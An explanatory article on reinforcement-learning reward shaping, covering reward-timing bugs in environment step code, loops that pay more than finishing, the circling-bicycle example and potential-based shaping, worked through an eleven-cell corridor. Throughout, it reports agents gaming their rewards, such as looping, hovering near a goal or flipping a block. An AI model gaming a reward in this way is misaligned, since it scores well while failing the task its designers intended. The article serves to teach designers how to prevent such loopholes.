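# Reward-shaping bugs and exploitable reward timing in reinforcement learning

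## Auxiliary rewards and the moment they are paid

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from the consequences of earlier ones. The program is called the agent, and it acts on an environment, such as a board game, a simulated robot arm or a racing track. At each step, the agent picks an action, the environment moves from its current state to a new one, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to make the total reward as large as possible.

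*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) represents a single step, or transition, as a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Much of the trouble with reward timing comes from rewards that belong to one transition but end up in another.

Many tasks have a natural end. The run from a starting state to that end is an episode, and the state that closes it is a terminal state. The task reward is the reward that expresses what the designer wants done, and it is often as bare as 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Over an episode the agent collects a return, the sum of its rewards with later ones weighted down:

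return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, γ = 0.99, so a reward of 1 contributes 0.86 to the return if it is 15 steps ahead and 0.84 if it is 17 steps ahead. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the interaction could go on forever, provided that γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also gives the agent an incentive to collect rewards sooner.

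### A corridor of eleven cells

Most of the faults that matter here can be shown in a corridor small enough to work out by hand. Its cells are numbered 0 to 10. The agent starts in cell 0 and moves one cell left or right at each step, except that moving left from cell 0 leaves it in place. Reaching cell 10 gives a task reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives a reward of 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. *Create a Custom Environment*, a Farama Foundation tutorial for the reinforcement-learning library Gymnasium, uses the same scheme in a two-dimensional grid, where reaching the target gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0.

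The best policy is to walk right ten times. The reward comes with the tenth step, nine steps after the first, so the return is 0.99⁹, or about 0.914. If the agent takes one step back along the way, it arrives two steps later and its return is 0.99¹¹, or about 0.895. Under the task reward, this detour lowers the return by only about 0.018, so an auxiliary reward of a few hundredths is enough to outweigh the loss.

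The value an agent loses by reaching the goal later depends on γ. Murphy works through a similar corridor with five cells. At γ = 0, only the move that enters the goal has any value, so the agent has no reason to prefer either direction in the other cells. At γ = 1, every move is worth exactly 1 because the agent can always turn round and reach the goal later, so the values again don't favour either direction. A γ between 0 and 1 favours the shortest path.

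None of this helps an agent that has never reached the goal. It has received only zero rewards, so it can't tell which direction is better. If it chooses left or right by coin toss, its chance of walking straight to cell 10 is 1 in 1,024, and it needs 110 steps on average to get there. That is manageable, but the average grows roughly with the square of the distance, so reaching a goal at cell 100 takes an average of 10,100 steps, even though a corridor is about the easiest place to explore. Murphy calls this condition, in which nearly all states and actions give no reward, sparse reward.

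Designers therefore often add a second reward for signs of progress. This is called an auxiliary reward, and adding it is called reward shaping. In the Farama Foundation's *Pusher*, a Gymnasium task, a simulated robot arm has to push a cylinder to a fixed spot by applying torques at seven joints. Random torques will rarely manage it, so at every step the reward deducts the distance between the cylinder and the spot, plus half the distance between the fingertip and the cylinder. A third deduction discourages large torques. The fingertip term is clearly auxiliary, because the fingertip's position doesn't matter as long as the cylinder reaches the spot.

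In Murphy's notation, the agent now learns from r + F, where r is the task reward and F is the auxiliary reward. The policy with the highest total r + F need not be the one with the highest total r. Murphy's example is a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it, leave it and touch it again instead of trying to win. An agent learning to ride a bicycle had a similar problem and rode in circles. One form of auxiliary reward, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged under certain conditions, but many auxiliary rewards do not take that form.

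### One step, in order

Whether an auxiliary reward does what its designer intended also depends on when the program calculates it. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the interface through which many training programs interact with their environments. Its two main calls are "reset" and "step". Reset puts the environment in an initial state and returns a first observation, which is whatever the agent can see of that state. Step takes an action and returns the next observation, the reward and a signal for the end of the episode. Although step is a single call, it performs several operations in sequence. Suppose the agent is in cell 9 and is about to move right.

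In a simulator, the agent's action takes effect at once and the clock stops while the agent decides, so little can go wrong with the timing. *The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a walking robot for reinforcement learning research, points out that on a physical robot time passes both between the observation and the action and between the action and the next observation. The robot's designers put the spare time in each step after the motor command, so that the command has as long as possible to take effect before the sensors are read. A reward calculated from an earlier reading would largely reflect the robot's state before it moved.

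The simulator then advances the environment, which in robot simulators usually takes several small physics steps. The documentation of mjlab, a framework for training simulated robots, gives the example of 2-millisecond physics steps, with ten to each environment step, which makes 50 decisions a second. A reward calculated after the first physics step would come too early, and one added up inside the loop would be counted ten times when the designer may have meant it to count once. A cruder mistake is to advance the environment late or not at all, which has its own category in *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021), a classification of bugs.

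Towers and colleagues write the reward as R(s, a, s′), a function of the state before the action, the action, and the state after it. For the agent in the corridor, R(9, right, 10) = 1. Suppose instead that the code computes the reward from the agent's position before the move. It returns 0 for cell 9, the move takes the agent to cell 10, and the episode ends with no later step in which to give the 1, so the agent never receives the task reward. Before version 5, Pusher had a similar bug, in which both of its distance terms used the state from before the physics step. Pusher episodes end only after a fixed number of steps, never on success, so the bug delayed the reward by one step but did not remove a reward for finishing.

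The program must also check whether the episode has ended, either because the task succeeded or failed (termination) or because a time limit cut it off (truncation). The order of this check and the reward calculation varies. *Make your own custom environment*, a tutorial for Gymnasium's predecessor, Gym, checks for arrival first and uses the result to set the reward. Isaac Lab, a framework that trains many copies of a simulated robot in parallel, also computes its end signals before its rewards. Either order is safe if both calculations read the same state and neither changes it. But if the program misses the arrival in cell 10, the agent can collect the reward of 1 repeatedly by stepping back to cell 9 and forward again. The 2021 fault classification includes missing or wrongly detected terminal states.

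If the episode has ended, the environment may reset, which can introduce stale data. Isaac Lab resets the finished copies within the same step, after computing the rewards and before gathering the observations. The training program therefore receives the reward for reaching cell 10 with an observation of cell 0 from the next episode. A progress reward is an auxiliary reward for getting closer to the goal since the last step. If it added 0.1 for each cell gained and subtracted 0.1 for each cell lost, calculating it after the reset would register a move from cell 9 to cell 0 and subtract 0.9, leaving the agent with 0.1 of the reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

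The new state can also be out of date. According to Isaac Lab's *Known Issues*, camera images and contact-sensor readings keep their old values after a reset until the next simulation step. A reward computed from a contact sensor before that step may credit the agent for a touch from the previous episode.

Finally, the agent receives its observation, and the training program stores the transition for learning. Even a reward that the environment computed correctly can be mishandled at this step. Many algorithms bootstrap, meaning they use the estimated value of the next state in place of rewards they have not yet seen. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common bugs here. One is an off-by-one error that pairs the last such estimate with the wrong transition. The other is a failure to pass on the signal that an episode has ended, so that value from one episode leaks into the one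 before. It also warns that a broken environment can still produce a good learning curve, for instance when the reward leaks information about the future. A rising curve is therefore weak evidence that the reward is timed correctly.

### Reward hacking, and the part of it that concerns timing

Reward hacking is the broader term for scoring well on a reward without doing the task the designer intended. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title term for much the same behaviour, of which they had collected around 60 examples by then. In one, a robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block upside down instead. Giving that reward earlier, later or only once would not have helped, because it measured the wrong thing.

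In a boat-racing game, an agent received an auxiliary reward for hitting green blocks along the course. It went in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over. Hitting blocks was a reasonable measure of progress, since a boat that follows the course does hit them, but the agent could collect the reward from the same block repeatedly. This section covers similar cases, where the designer has chosen a sensible sign of progress but the fault lies in when the reward is given, how often the agent can collect it, or in what order the program computes it.

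These loopholes are flaws in the reward, not in the learning algorithm. Krakovna and colleagues observe that, for someone building algorithms, an agent that finds such a loophole is a good sign, because it has achieved the objective it was given. They add that a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one misses. An auxiliary reward that caused no trouble with one learner can therefore fail with a better one, even if the reward hasn't changed.

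It is cheaper to look for the loophole before training than to wait for the agent to find it. Six questions cover most of the ground, and each has a version that fits the corridor:

1. Does a loop pay? If the agent steps between cells 8 and 9 indefinitely, does it collect more than it would by entering cell 10?
2. What form does the reward have? Paying an agent for being in cell 9 is different from paying it for getting there from cell 8, and different again if it must give the payment back when it leaves.
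3. When does the program compute it, and from which state: the one before the move, the one after it, or the one after a reset?
4. What happens at the end of the episode? Success, failure and a time limit may each call for different treatment.
5. Can the agent earn it again? A bonus for first reaching cell 5 needs some record that the agent has already had it.
6. Who supplies it? A formula pays the same for the same move every time. A person watching the agent, or a model trained on such a person's judgements, may not.

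## Comparing the pay for looping with the pay for finishing

A designer can work out on paper, before training, whether an agent would collect more reward by looping than by finishing the task. A reward loop is a sequence of states that the agent can repeat and that gives a positive total reward each time. The designer compares the reward the agent would collect by repeating the loop with the reward it would collect by completing the task, starting from the same state in both cases.

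### What a loop is worth

Suppose a loop takes k steps and pays c on its first step. The first payment counts in full. The second comes k steps later, so it counts for γᵏc, the third for γ²ᵏc, and so on. If the agent repeats the loop for ever, the sum is

c + γᵏc + γ²ᵏc + … = c / (1 − γᵏ).

A reward j steps into the loop is worth γʲ times as much as the same reward at the first step. If a loop contains several rewards or penalties, c is their total after discounting each one back to the first step.

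With γ = 0.99, a two-step loop that gives a reward of 0.1 on its first step has a discounted return of 0.1/0.0199, or about 5.03, if the agent repeats it forever. That is about five times the task reward in the corridor, even though each reward from the loop is only a tenth of the task reward.

In the simplest loop, the agent earns a reward w for every step it spends near the goal, so staying there forever is worth w/(1 − γ). Suppose γ = 0.99 and the corridor gives a reward of 0.02 for each step that ends in cell 8 or cell 9. An agent in cell 9 that moves back and forth between them forever earns a discounted total of 2. Entering cell 10 instead earns 1 and ends the per-step reward. The agent therefore does best by hovering, which means staying near the goal without completing the task because staying earns more. Finishing would be better only if the per-step reward were below 0.01.

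Dividing a loop's average reward per step by 1 − γ gives a quick estimate of its discounted return. The two-step loop above averages 0.05 a step, so the estimate is 5, close to the exact 5.03. A 20-step loop that gives a reward of 1 at its start also averages 0.05, and its exact return is 5.49. The length of the loop hardly matters here, so a designer who looks only for quick back-and-forth movements can miss a long circuit that yields just as much reward. The same calculation applies to a bonus for a repeatable event, such as touching a ball.

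### A one-sided progress reward in the corridor

If we replace the wage with a reward of 0.1 for each step closer to cell 10 and nothing for a step away, we have a one-sided progress reward. Such a reward is easy to write, because a designer who wants to encourage forward steps may not think about backward ones.

An agent that walks straight to the goal collects ten bonuses of 0.1 and the task reward. After discounting, the bonuses total 0.956 and the task reward is worth 0.914, so the agent's return is about 1.87. An agent that steps back and forth forever between its starting cell, cell 0, and cell 1 collects 0.1 on every other step, for a return of about 5.03.

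The agent gets the highest return by walking as close to the goal as it can without reaching it and then looping, because every step on the way is rewarded but only every second step in the loop is. Walking nine steps to cell 9 earns 0.865, and stepping back and forth from there adds 4.545, for a return of about 5.41.

The agent chooses between looping and finishing in cell 9. If it loops, its first step is backwards and earns nothing, so looping is worth 0.99 × 5.03, or about 4.97. If it finishes, it gets 0.1 for moving closer plus the goal reward. Finishing is therefore better only if the goal reward is more than about 4.87, but the actual reward is 1.

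A penalty of 0.1 for each step away from the goal removes the incentive to loop. From cell 9, a step back gives a reward of −0.1, and the step forward gives +0.1 one step later, which is worth 0.099 after discounting. Each loop loses 0.001, and looping forever loses a discounted total of about 0.05. Finishing would be better than looping even if the goal gave no reward.

| Policy, starting in cell 0 | Return if a step away costs nothing | Return if a step away costs 0.1 |
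|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to cell 10 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| Step back and forth between cells 0 and 1 | 5.03 | 0.05 |
| Walk to cell 9, then step back and forth | 5.41 | 0.82 |

The penalty for stepping back doesn't affect an agent that walks straight to the goal. Safety-Gymnasium, a current software package, also rewards approach and penalizes retreat in *Goal*, a set of tasks in which a simulated robot travels to a target. The reward at each step is (last distance − present distance) × β. The documentation calls β a discount factor, but here it only scales the reward. Before discounting, the gains and losses add up to zero over any path that ends at the same distance from a fixed target as it began.

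The loop at the start of the corridor is still worth 0.05 because the agent steps forward first, so the reward comes one step before the penalty and is discounted less. A longer loop puts more steps between them. Walking from cell 0 to cell 9 and back forever returns about 0.45, even though each circuit would add up to zero without discounting. This is harmless in the corridor because finishing returns 1.87. Potential-based shaping, which takes a slightly different form, removes the remainder left by discounting and provably creates no loop worth preferring.

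### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known loop of this kind comes from an experiment with a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep the bicycle upright while riding it to a goal 1,000 metres from the start. They used Sarsa(λ), an algorithm that estimates the return following each action and updates the estimate as rewards arrive. The parameter λ controls how far back along the agent's recent actions each update reaches.

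*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998), an article in a Danish physics magazine, describes the stage in which the agent learned only to balance. The agent received the bicycle's lean, the position of the handlebars and how fast these were changing. At each step it chose how hard to turn the handlebars, and it could also shift its weight to one side. The only reward was a penalty for falling. After each fall, the bicycle went back to the same starting point. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was 7 metres. On average, an agent fell about 500 times before it could balance for 1,000 seconds, at which point training stopped. Nothing in this stage rewarded going anywhere, so an agent could have completed it by riding in circles for 1,000 seconds.

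In the second problem, the reward encouraged progress towards the goal, but the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the positive reward forever, according to Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. Ignoring small effects of discounting, a loop can produce endless positive reward in this way only if riding away loses less reward than riding closer gains.

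Other retellings differ in the details. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the bicycle circles the goal at varying distances. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, describe small circles and a reward for moving near the goal. Parr's lecture slides, *Shaping* (2024), present the story as a warning about a reward for balancing.

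The reward a bicycle earns by circling depends on where the circle is relative to the goal. Suppose the bicycle is rewarded for every metre it gets closer to the goal and not penalised for moving away. If it rides a circle of radius r with the goal outside, it gets 2r closer and then 2r farther away on each lap. It is therefore rewarded for 2r metres of progress while riding 2πr metres, or about 0.32 metres of progress for each metre ridden. After 3.1 kilometres of circling, it has earned as much progress reward as it would from the whole 1,000-metre journey. A circle centred exactly on the goal earns nothing, because the distance never changes. An off-centre circle with the goal inside it earns something, but for less than 2r metres of progress a lap.

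So the plan with the highest return would be the same as in the corridor, which is to ride most of the way to the goal and then circle just short of it. But circling at the start is nearly as good. In the corridor, the loop at the start returns 5.03 and the loop beside the goal returns 5.41, so an agent that settles for the first loop it finds loses only 7% of the best return. The reward is consistent with circling in either place, and the retellings are poor evidence of where the agent circled, though better evidence that it did.

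Parr's version involves a different mechanism. The agent receives the same reward for balancing whether the bicycle goes straight or in circles. It would prefer circles only if heading for the goal risked a fall or if arriving ended the reward. A penalty for moving away from the goal would not remove that incentive, because the agent would still be rewarded for balancing.

An agent may also go in circles because it can't ride straight. *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle* (Cook, 2004) mentions a reinforcement-learning bicycle that still couldn't ride in a straight line after 1,700 practice rides. It is therefore worth adding up the reward the agent got from circling. If the total is less than finishing would have given, the agent has not learned the task yet and more training may help.

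### The same fault on a grid

Harutyunyan and colleagues built a smaller version of the bicycle problem in which the loop is easier to study. The agent starts in one corner of a 20 × 20 grid and gets a positive reward for reaching the opposite corner. They added a reward of 1 for every move right or down, the two directions that lead to the goal, and nothing for a move left or up. The discount factor was 0.99, and an episode ended at the goal or after 10,000 steps.

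This is the corridor's one-sided reward with values ten times as large, so the break-even point is ten times as high. From a cell next to the goal, finishing beats stepping back and forth only if the goal reward is more than about 48.7. There may be an even better loop, because the reward depends on the direction of the move, even if the agent doesn't get anywhere. If a move into the wall leaves the agent in place, it can stand on the bottom edge and push downwards for a reward of 1 per step. That is worth 100, so the goal reward would need to be 99 to match it.

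In 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent with this reward discovered the loop and reached the goal less and less readily as training went on. A decline after early success suggests that the agent has found something that earns more reward than reaching the goal. An agent that simply can't find the goal usually performs badly from the start and doesn't improve.

In the same paper, the authors tried a one-sided reward on cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. They rewarded the agent for moving the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. This did much less damage, because the aim in cart-pole is to keep the episode going as long as possible, and an endless loop does that. The comparison between looping and finishing therefore applies only to tasks that the agent can finish. The cart-pole reward was still slightly wrong, because an agent that held the pole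 perfectly still would earn none of it.

### What moves the break-even point

The corridor figure of 4.87 holds only for one discount factor, episodes with no time limit, and rewards of 0.1. Changing any of these alters the figure, sometimes by a lot.

The discount factor has the largest effect. With a shaping reward of 0.1, an agent in cell 9 finishes only if the goal reward is more than 0.1γ/(1 − γ²) − 0.1.

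| Discount factor γ | Goal reward at which finishing breaks even | Value in cell 0 of a goal reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 4.87 | 0.91 |
| 0.999 | 49.87 | 0.99 |

With a goal reward of 1, the best policy switches from finishing to looping at γ ≈ 0.956. People often change γ for reasons unrelated to loops. Harutyunyan and colleagues tuned it separately for each form of reward they tried on cart-pole, and the best values ranged from 0.4 to 0.99. Over that range, the value of a two-step loop that yields a reward of 0.1 each time around rises from 0.12 to 5.03, so a reward that passed the check at one value of γ needs checking again at another.

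Lowering γ until the loop is no longer worthwhile also shrinks the value of a distant goal. At γ = 0.9, the corridor's task reward is worth 0.39 in cell 0, which is enough. If the goal were 100 steps away, the reward would be worth about 0.00003.

A time limit caps the number of times the agent can go round the loop. If the episode stops after a fixed number of steps and nothing later counts, an agent that has just reached cell 9 gets 1.1 for finishing. Twelve rounds of the loop are worth about 1.07 and thirteen about 1.14, so looping takes 26 steps to be worth more than finishing. Reaching cell 9 takes nine steps, so looping to the end is worth more than finishing at once under any limit of 35 steps or more. That is already a tight limit for a task that takes ten steps. A limit of 10,000 steps, as on the grid, makes practically no difference at γ = 0.99, since 99% of a loop's value comes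 in its first 460 steps or so. Without discounting, only the time limit keeps the loop's value finite. With γ = 1 and a limit of 1,000 steps, the agent has time for 495 rounds from cell 9, and the goal reward would have to be 49.4 for finishing to match looping.

If the agent can see how much time is left, it earns more by looping until just before the limit and then finishing than by looping to the end or finishing at once. Each extra round before finishing adds 0.099 and delays the final 1.1 by two steps, which lowers its value by about 0.022. With a limit of 100 steps, the best policy reaches cell 9 on the ninth step, goes back and forth 45 times and enters cell 10 on the hundredth. It completes the task in every episode, so its success rate is 100%, and the fault shows only in the length of the episodes.

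All this assumes that the learning algorithm treats the time limit as the end of the rewards. An algorithm that bootstraps at the cut-off, using an estimate of the rewards that would have followed, may value the loop as though there were no limit.

Only the ratio between the rewards affects the comparison, so multiplying the goal's reward by five has the same effect as dividing the progress reward by five. With a goal worth 1 and γ = 0.99, the progress reward has to fall from 0.1 to about 0.02 a step before finishing gives the agent in cell 9 a higher return than looping. Forbes and colleagues describe this kind of tuning, in which the designer multiplies the auxiliary reward by smaller and smaller factors until the bad behaviour disappears. They point out that it carries no general guarantee of preserving the best policy and can make the auxiliary reward less useful. At γ = 0.999, the limit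 on the corridor's progress reward drops to 0.002 a step, which may be too small to guide the agent.

### Why a larger goal reward is a fragile cure

In the corridor, raising the goal reward above 4.87 makes finishing the best policy, even if the progress reward stays the same. But with a goal reward of 5, finishing returns 5.52 and the loop beside the goal returns 5.41, a difference of about 2%. A learning algorithm works from estimates, and an error of a few per cent would be enough to make it select the loop instead.

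A much larger goal reward widens the margin, but it still has to exceed the return from the best loop in the environment, which the designer may not have found. On the grid, a designer who had noticed only the back-and-forth loop might set the goal's reward at 60, which is more than that loop earns but less than the agent can earn by pushing against the wall.

The risk of failure also raises the goal reward needed to make finishing worth more than looping. Suppose the last move in the corridor succeeds only half the time, and otherwise ends the episode with no reward. The loop is still worth 4.97, but an attempt to finish is worth half the return from success, so the goal reward must now be about 9.85. Early in training, an agent often fails at the final step, so a loop without that risk looks most attractive then. Parr's bicycle, which keeps circling because turning towards the goal is dangerous,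 would be an example. Parr calls balancing the sizes of the two rewards "tricky in practice".

A goal reward of 500 makes no difference to an agent that has never reached the goal, while the loop at the start of the corridor gives reward from the first step. If the agent settles into that loop early, its estimates won't include the goal reward, even if finishing would earn far more. A longer route to the goal makes this more likely.

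*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* quotes Sutton and Barto's textbook, which advises against using the reward to convey how to do the task, because an agent rewarded for subgoals might achieve them without achieving the real goal. The corridor example suggests that this advice is stricter than necessary. Both versions of the progress reward encourage the same subgoal, getting closer, but only the version that doesn't penalize stepping back makes the agent stay away from cell 10. With the penalty, the designer also doesn't have to guess how large the goal reward must be, since in the corridor the penalty works for any positive goal reward and any γ between 0 and 1.

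## Paying for progress as a difference of potentials

The penalty for stepping back worked in the corridor because the agent had to give back, on each retreat, what it had earned by advancing. Potential-based shaping makes that repayment exact. The designer assigns each state a number Φ (phi), its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. At every step, the agent then receives the auxiliary reward

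F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

A natural choice in the corridor is Φ = 0.1 × cell number, except that cell 10 has potential 0 because the episode ends there. Moving from cell 8 to cell 9 gives 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.091, and moving back gives 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.108. An agent that starts in cell 8, steps to cell 9 and returns receives 0.091 − 0.99 × 0.108, or about −0.016. If it repeats the loop forever, it loses 0.8 in total, which is exactly the potential of cell 8.

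### Why the terms cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding a shaping reward F of this form to the task reward does not change which policies are optimal, whatever potential the designer chooses.

The proof is a matter of adding up. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its discounted auxiliary rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

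The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later state. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the potential is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term approaches zero as T grows, so over an endless episode the shaping reward adds −Φ(s₀) to the return. The agent can't influence this amount, because it depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from s₀ changes by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. This holds even if the environment is random, because the sum is the same along every path.

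The differences between policies' returns also stay the same, as well as their order. In cell 9, for example, entering the goal gives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 with the auxiliary reward, and stepping back and forth forever gives −0.9. Without the auxiliary reward, the two returns are 1 and 0, so finishing is better by exactly 1 in both cases. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper, points out that near-optimal policies therefore remain near-optimal. This matters because few learners find the exact optimum.

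Klassen lists further conditions for undiscounted tasks, where γ = 1. Every policy must eventually reach an end state after which there is no more reward, and that state must have a potential of 0.

### What the necessity result claims

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an auxiliary reward that is not potential-based may make a worse policy optimal "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an environment and its rewards). Harutyunyan and colleagues explain in a footnote that this result assumes the designer knows nothing about how the environment moves from state to state. So each reward outside the potential-based form does harm in some task, but not necessarily in the designer's own.

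Such a task can be constructed for any F that is not potential-based. Suppose F gives the same discounted total, G(s), along every endless path from a state s. That total is the first reward plus the discounted remainder, so G(s) = F + γG(s′), where s′ is the next state. Rearranged, this is the potential-based form with Φ = −G. So if F does not have that form, two endless paths from some state must give different totals. The task can then offer the agent a choice between those two paths, with a task reward that favours the path with the lower total by less than the difference. The agent will then choose the wrong path.

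When the task is known, other forms of shaping reward can also be safe. Neither of the corridor's progress rewards is exactly potential-based, but the two-sided one, which penalises stepping back, is harmless there, and so is the one-sided one if the goal reward is large enough. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all the transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve them without any analysis of the task.

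Ng and colleagues trace some well-known shaping bugs to rewards that are not a difference of potentials. Klassen gives the example of the bicycle and quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's report that it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

### Leaving out the discount factor

The formula looks like a plain difference, so it is easy to write Φ(next) − Φ(current) and forget γ. The error this introduces is simple to isolate:

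Φ(next) − Φ(current) = [γΦ(next) − Φ(current)] + (1 − γ)Φ(next).

The bracketed part is the correct shaping term. The remainder is a small extra reward for being in high-potential states, and later steps never cancel it. In the corridor, a step into cell 9 gives 0.1 instead of 0.091, a difference of 0.009 that nobody is likely to notice in a reward log.

Over an endless episode, the wages add up to a weighted average of the potentials of the cells the agent visits, because the weights (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on sum to 1. For an agent that starts in cell 9 and steps back and forth between cells 8 and 9, the average is about 0.85. Entering cell 10 earns no wage because its potential is 0. The advantage of finishing therefore falls from 1 to about 0.15.

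| Auxiliary reward | Return from cell 9: enter cell 10 | Return from cell 9: step back and forth forever | Advantage of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Φ = 0.1 × cell number, with γ | 0.10 | −0.90 | 1.00 |
| Φ = 0.1 × cell number, without γ | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Φ = 0.2 × cell number, without γ | −0.80 | −0.10 | −0.70 |
| Φ = −0.1 × distance to goal, with γ | 1.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
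| Φ = −0.1 × distance to goal, without γ | 1.10 | −0.05 | 1.15 |

With a positive potential, omitting γ from the shaping term gives the agent an incentive to hover. Hovering beats finishing at once if the average potential in the loop is larger than the goal reward. Either doubling the corridor's potential or adding an even chance of failing at the last step is enough to make hovering the better choice. In the second case, an attempt is worth −0.4 and hovering is worth −0.05. With γ included, hovering would be worth −0.9 and the agent would make the attempt. Raising γ doesn't help much, because the reward for each step of hovering gets smaller but later rewards are discounted less.

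With a negative potential, such as minus the distance to the goal, leaving out γ penalizes the agent for every step it spends away from the goal, which encourages it to finish. This is why the corridor's two-sided progress reward caused no trouble. The distance reward in Safety-Gymnasium's Goal tasks has the same form. A designer who works with distances can leave out γ for years without harm, then run into the bug on switching to a positive score such as "fraction of the task completed".

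The penalty can be harmful because it stops when the episode ends, whether the agent has succeeded or failed. Suppose cell 0 had a trapdoor that ended the episode, and the agent had not yet learned how to reach the goal. With the correct formula, falling through the trapdoor and staying in cell 0 forever would both give a total of 1.0. Without γ, falling would still give 1.0 but staying would give 0, so the agent would have a reason to fail quickly.

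In undiscounted tasks (γ = 1), the plain difference in potentials, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), equals the discounted form, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) gave the agent the plain difference in a maze experiment with γ = 1, and noted in a footnote that a smaller γ would have to multiply the new potential. Code copied from an undiscounted example into a discounted task will be missing this factor.

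Devlin and Kudenko also stress that γ in the formula must match the γ in the agent's update rule. The environment often computes the reward while γ is set in the learning algorithm, so someone may change γ in one place and forget the other. If the environment uses 0.99 and the agent trains with 0.999, each step carries an error of −0.009 × Φ(next). An agent with γ = 0.999 looks about a thousand steps ahead, so the errors add up to roughly −9 times the average potential. In a corridor where the goal is worth 1, stepping back and forth beside the goal would reduce the agent's return by about 7.65. Here the error discourages hovering, but in a longer task it could also discourage the agent from spending time in any promising state, including those on the way to the goal. If the environment's γ is larger than the agent's, the error has the opposite sign and rewards hovering.

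### Being paid to stand still

Even the correct formula can reward an agent for staying in place. At each step it receives γΦ(s) − Φ(s) = −(1 − γ)Φ(s), which is positive wherever the potential is negative. If the potential is −0.1 times the distance, cell 0 has a potential of −1. An agent that pushes left against the wall there receives 0.01 at each step, for a discounted total of 1.0 if it never stops. The loop from cell 8 to cell 9 and back now gives about +0.004. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, writes that no cycle yields a net benefit from potential-based shaping, but this is false for discounted totals where the potential is negative.

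The best policy remains the best because every other policy collects the same total auxiliary reward. An agent that walks straight from cell 0 to the goal also collects 1.0 in auxiliary reward, only sooner, and the task reward brings its return to 1.914. But the theorem applies to whole returns, and a learner early in training has seen only a few individual steps.

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return from each action in each state. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. Suppose all estimates start at 0, each update goes a tenth of the way, and the agent's first action in cell 0 is to push left. The estimate for left rises to 0.001 while right stays at 0, so an agent that picks the action with the higher estimate pushes left again. One step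 to the right would earn 0.109 and raise its estimate to 0.0109. But after a dozen pushes, the estimate for left is 0.0119, so right would still have the lower estimate after a single try. Continued random exploration will eventually correct this, but in a larger environment it may take impractically long.

Positive potentials have the opposite fault. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that a step which raises the potential by less than Φ(s) × (1 − γ)/γ earns a negative reward. (The paper's text says this happens at low potentials in the positive case, but its inequality implies high ones.) The corridor's steps of 0.1 are far too large for this to happen. If the same corridor had 1,000 cells and each step raised the potential by 0.001, every step towards the goal from cell 100 onwards, apart from the last,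 would earn a small negative reward. With the negative version, a step away from the goal would earn a small positive reward anywhere more than about 100 cells from the goal. Such small steps are normal in robot simulators where the agent makes 50 decisions a second.

They partly remedy this with a potential that grows exponentially with progress. The smallest step that earns a positive reward is then the same size everywhere, if the potential's offset suits the learner's starting estimates.

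### Scale and offset

Under the theorem, the designer can multiply Φ by any number or add any constant to it. Müller and Kudenko examine which choices help a learner that starts with given Q-values. The first update to each estimate raises it if the shaped reward is above (1 − γ) times the starting value and lowers it if the reward is below. This update should raise the estimate after progress, but not after standing still or retreating.

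The potential has to be scaled to fit the goal reward. Entering the goal from a state s gives the goal reward minus Φ(s), so for a learner whose estimates start at 0, the potential should lie between 0 and the goal reward. Then the last step of an episode gives a positive reward only if it reaches the goal. Φ = 0.1 × cell number barely meets this condition, because the final step gives 0.1. With 0.2 × cell number, the final step gives −0.8. Finishing is still the best policy, but an agent that reaches the goal for the first time gets a negative reward and becomes less likely to try it again.

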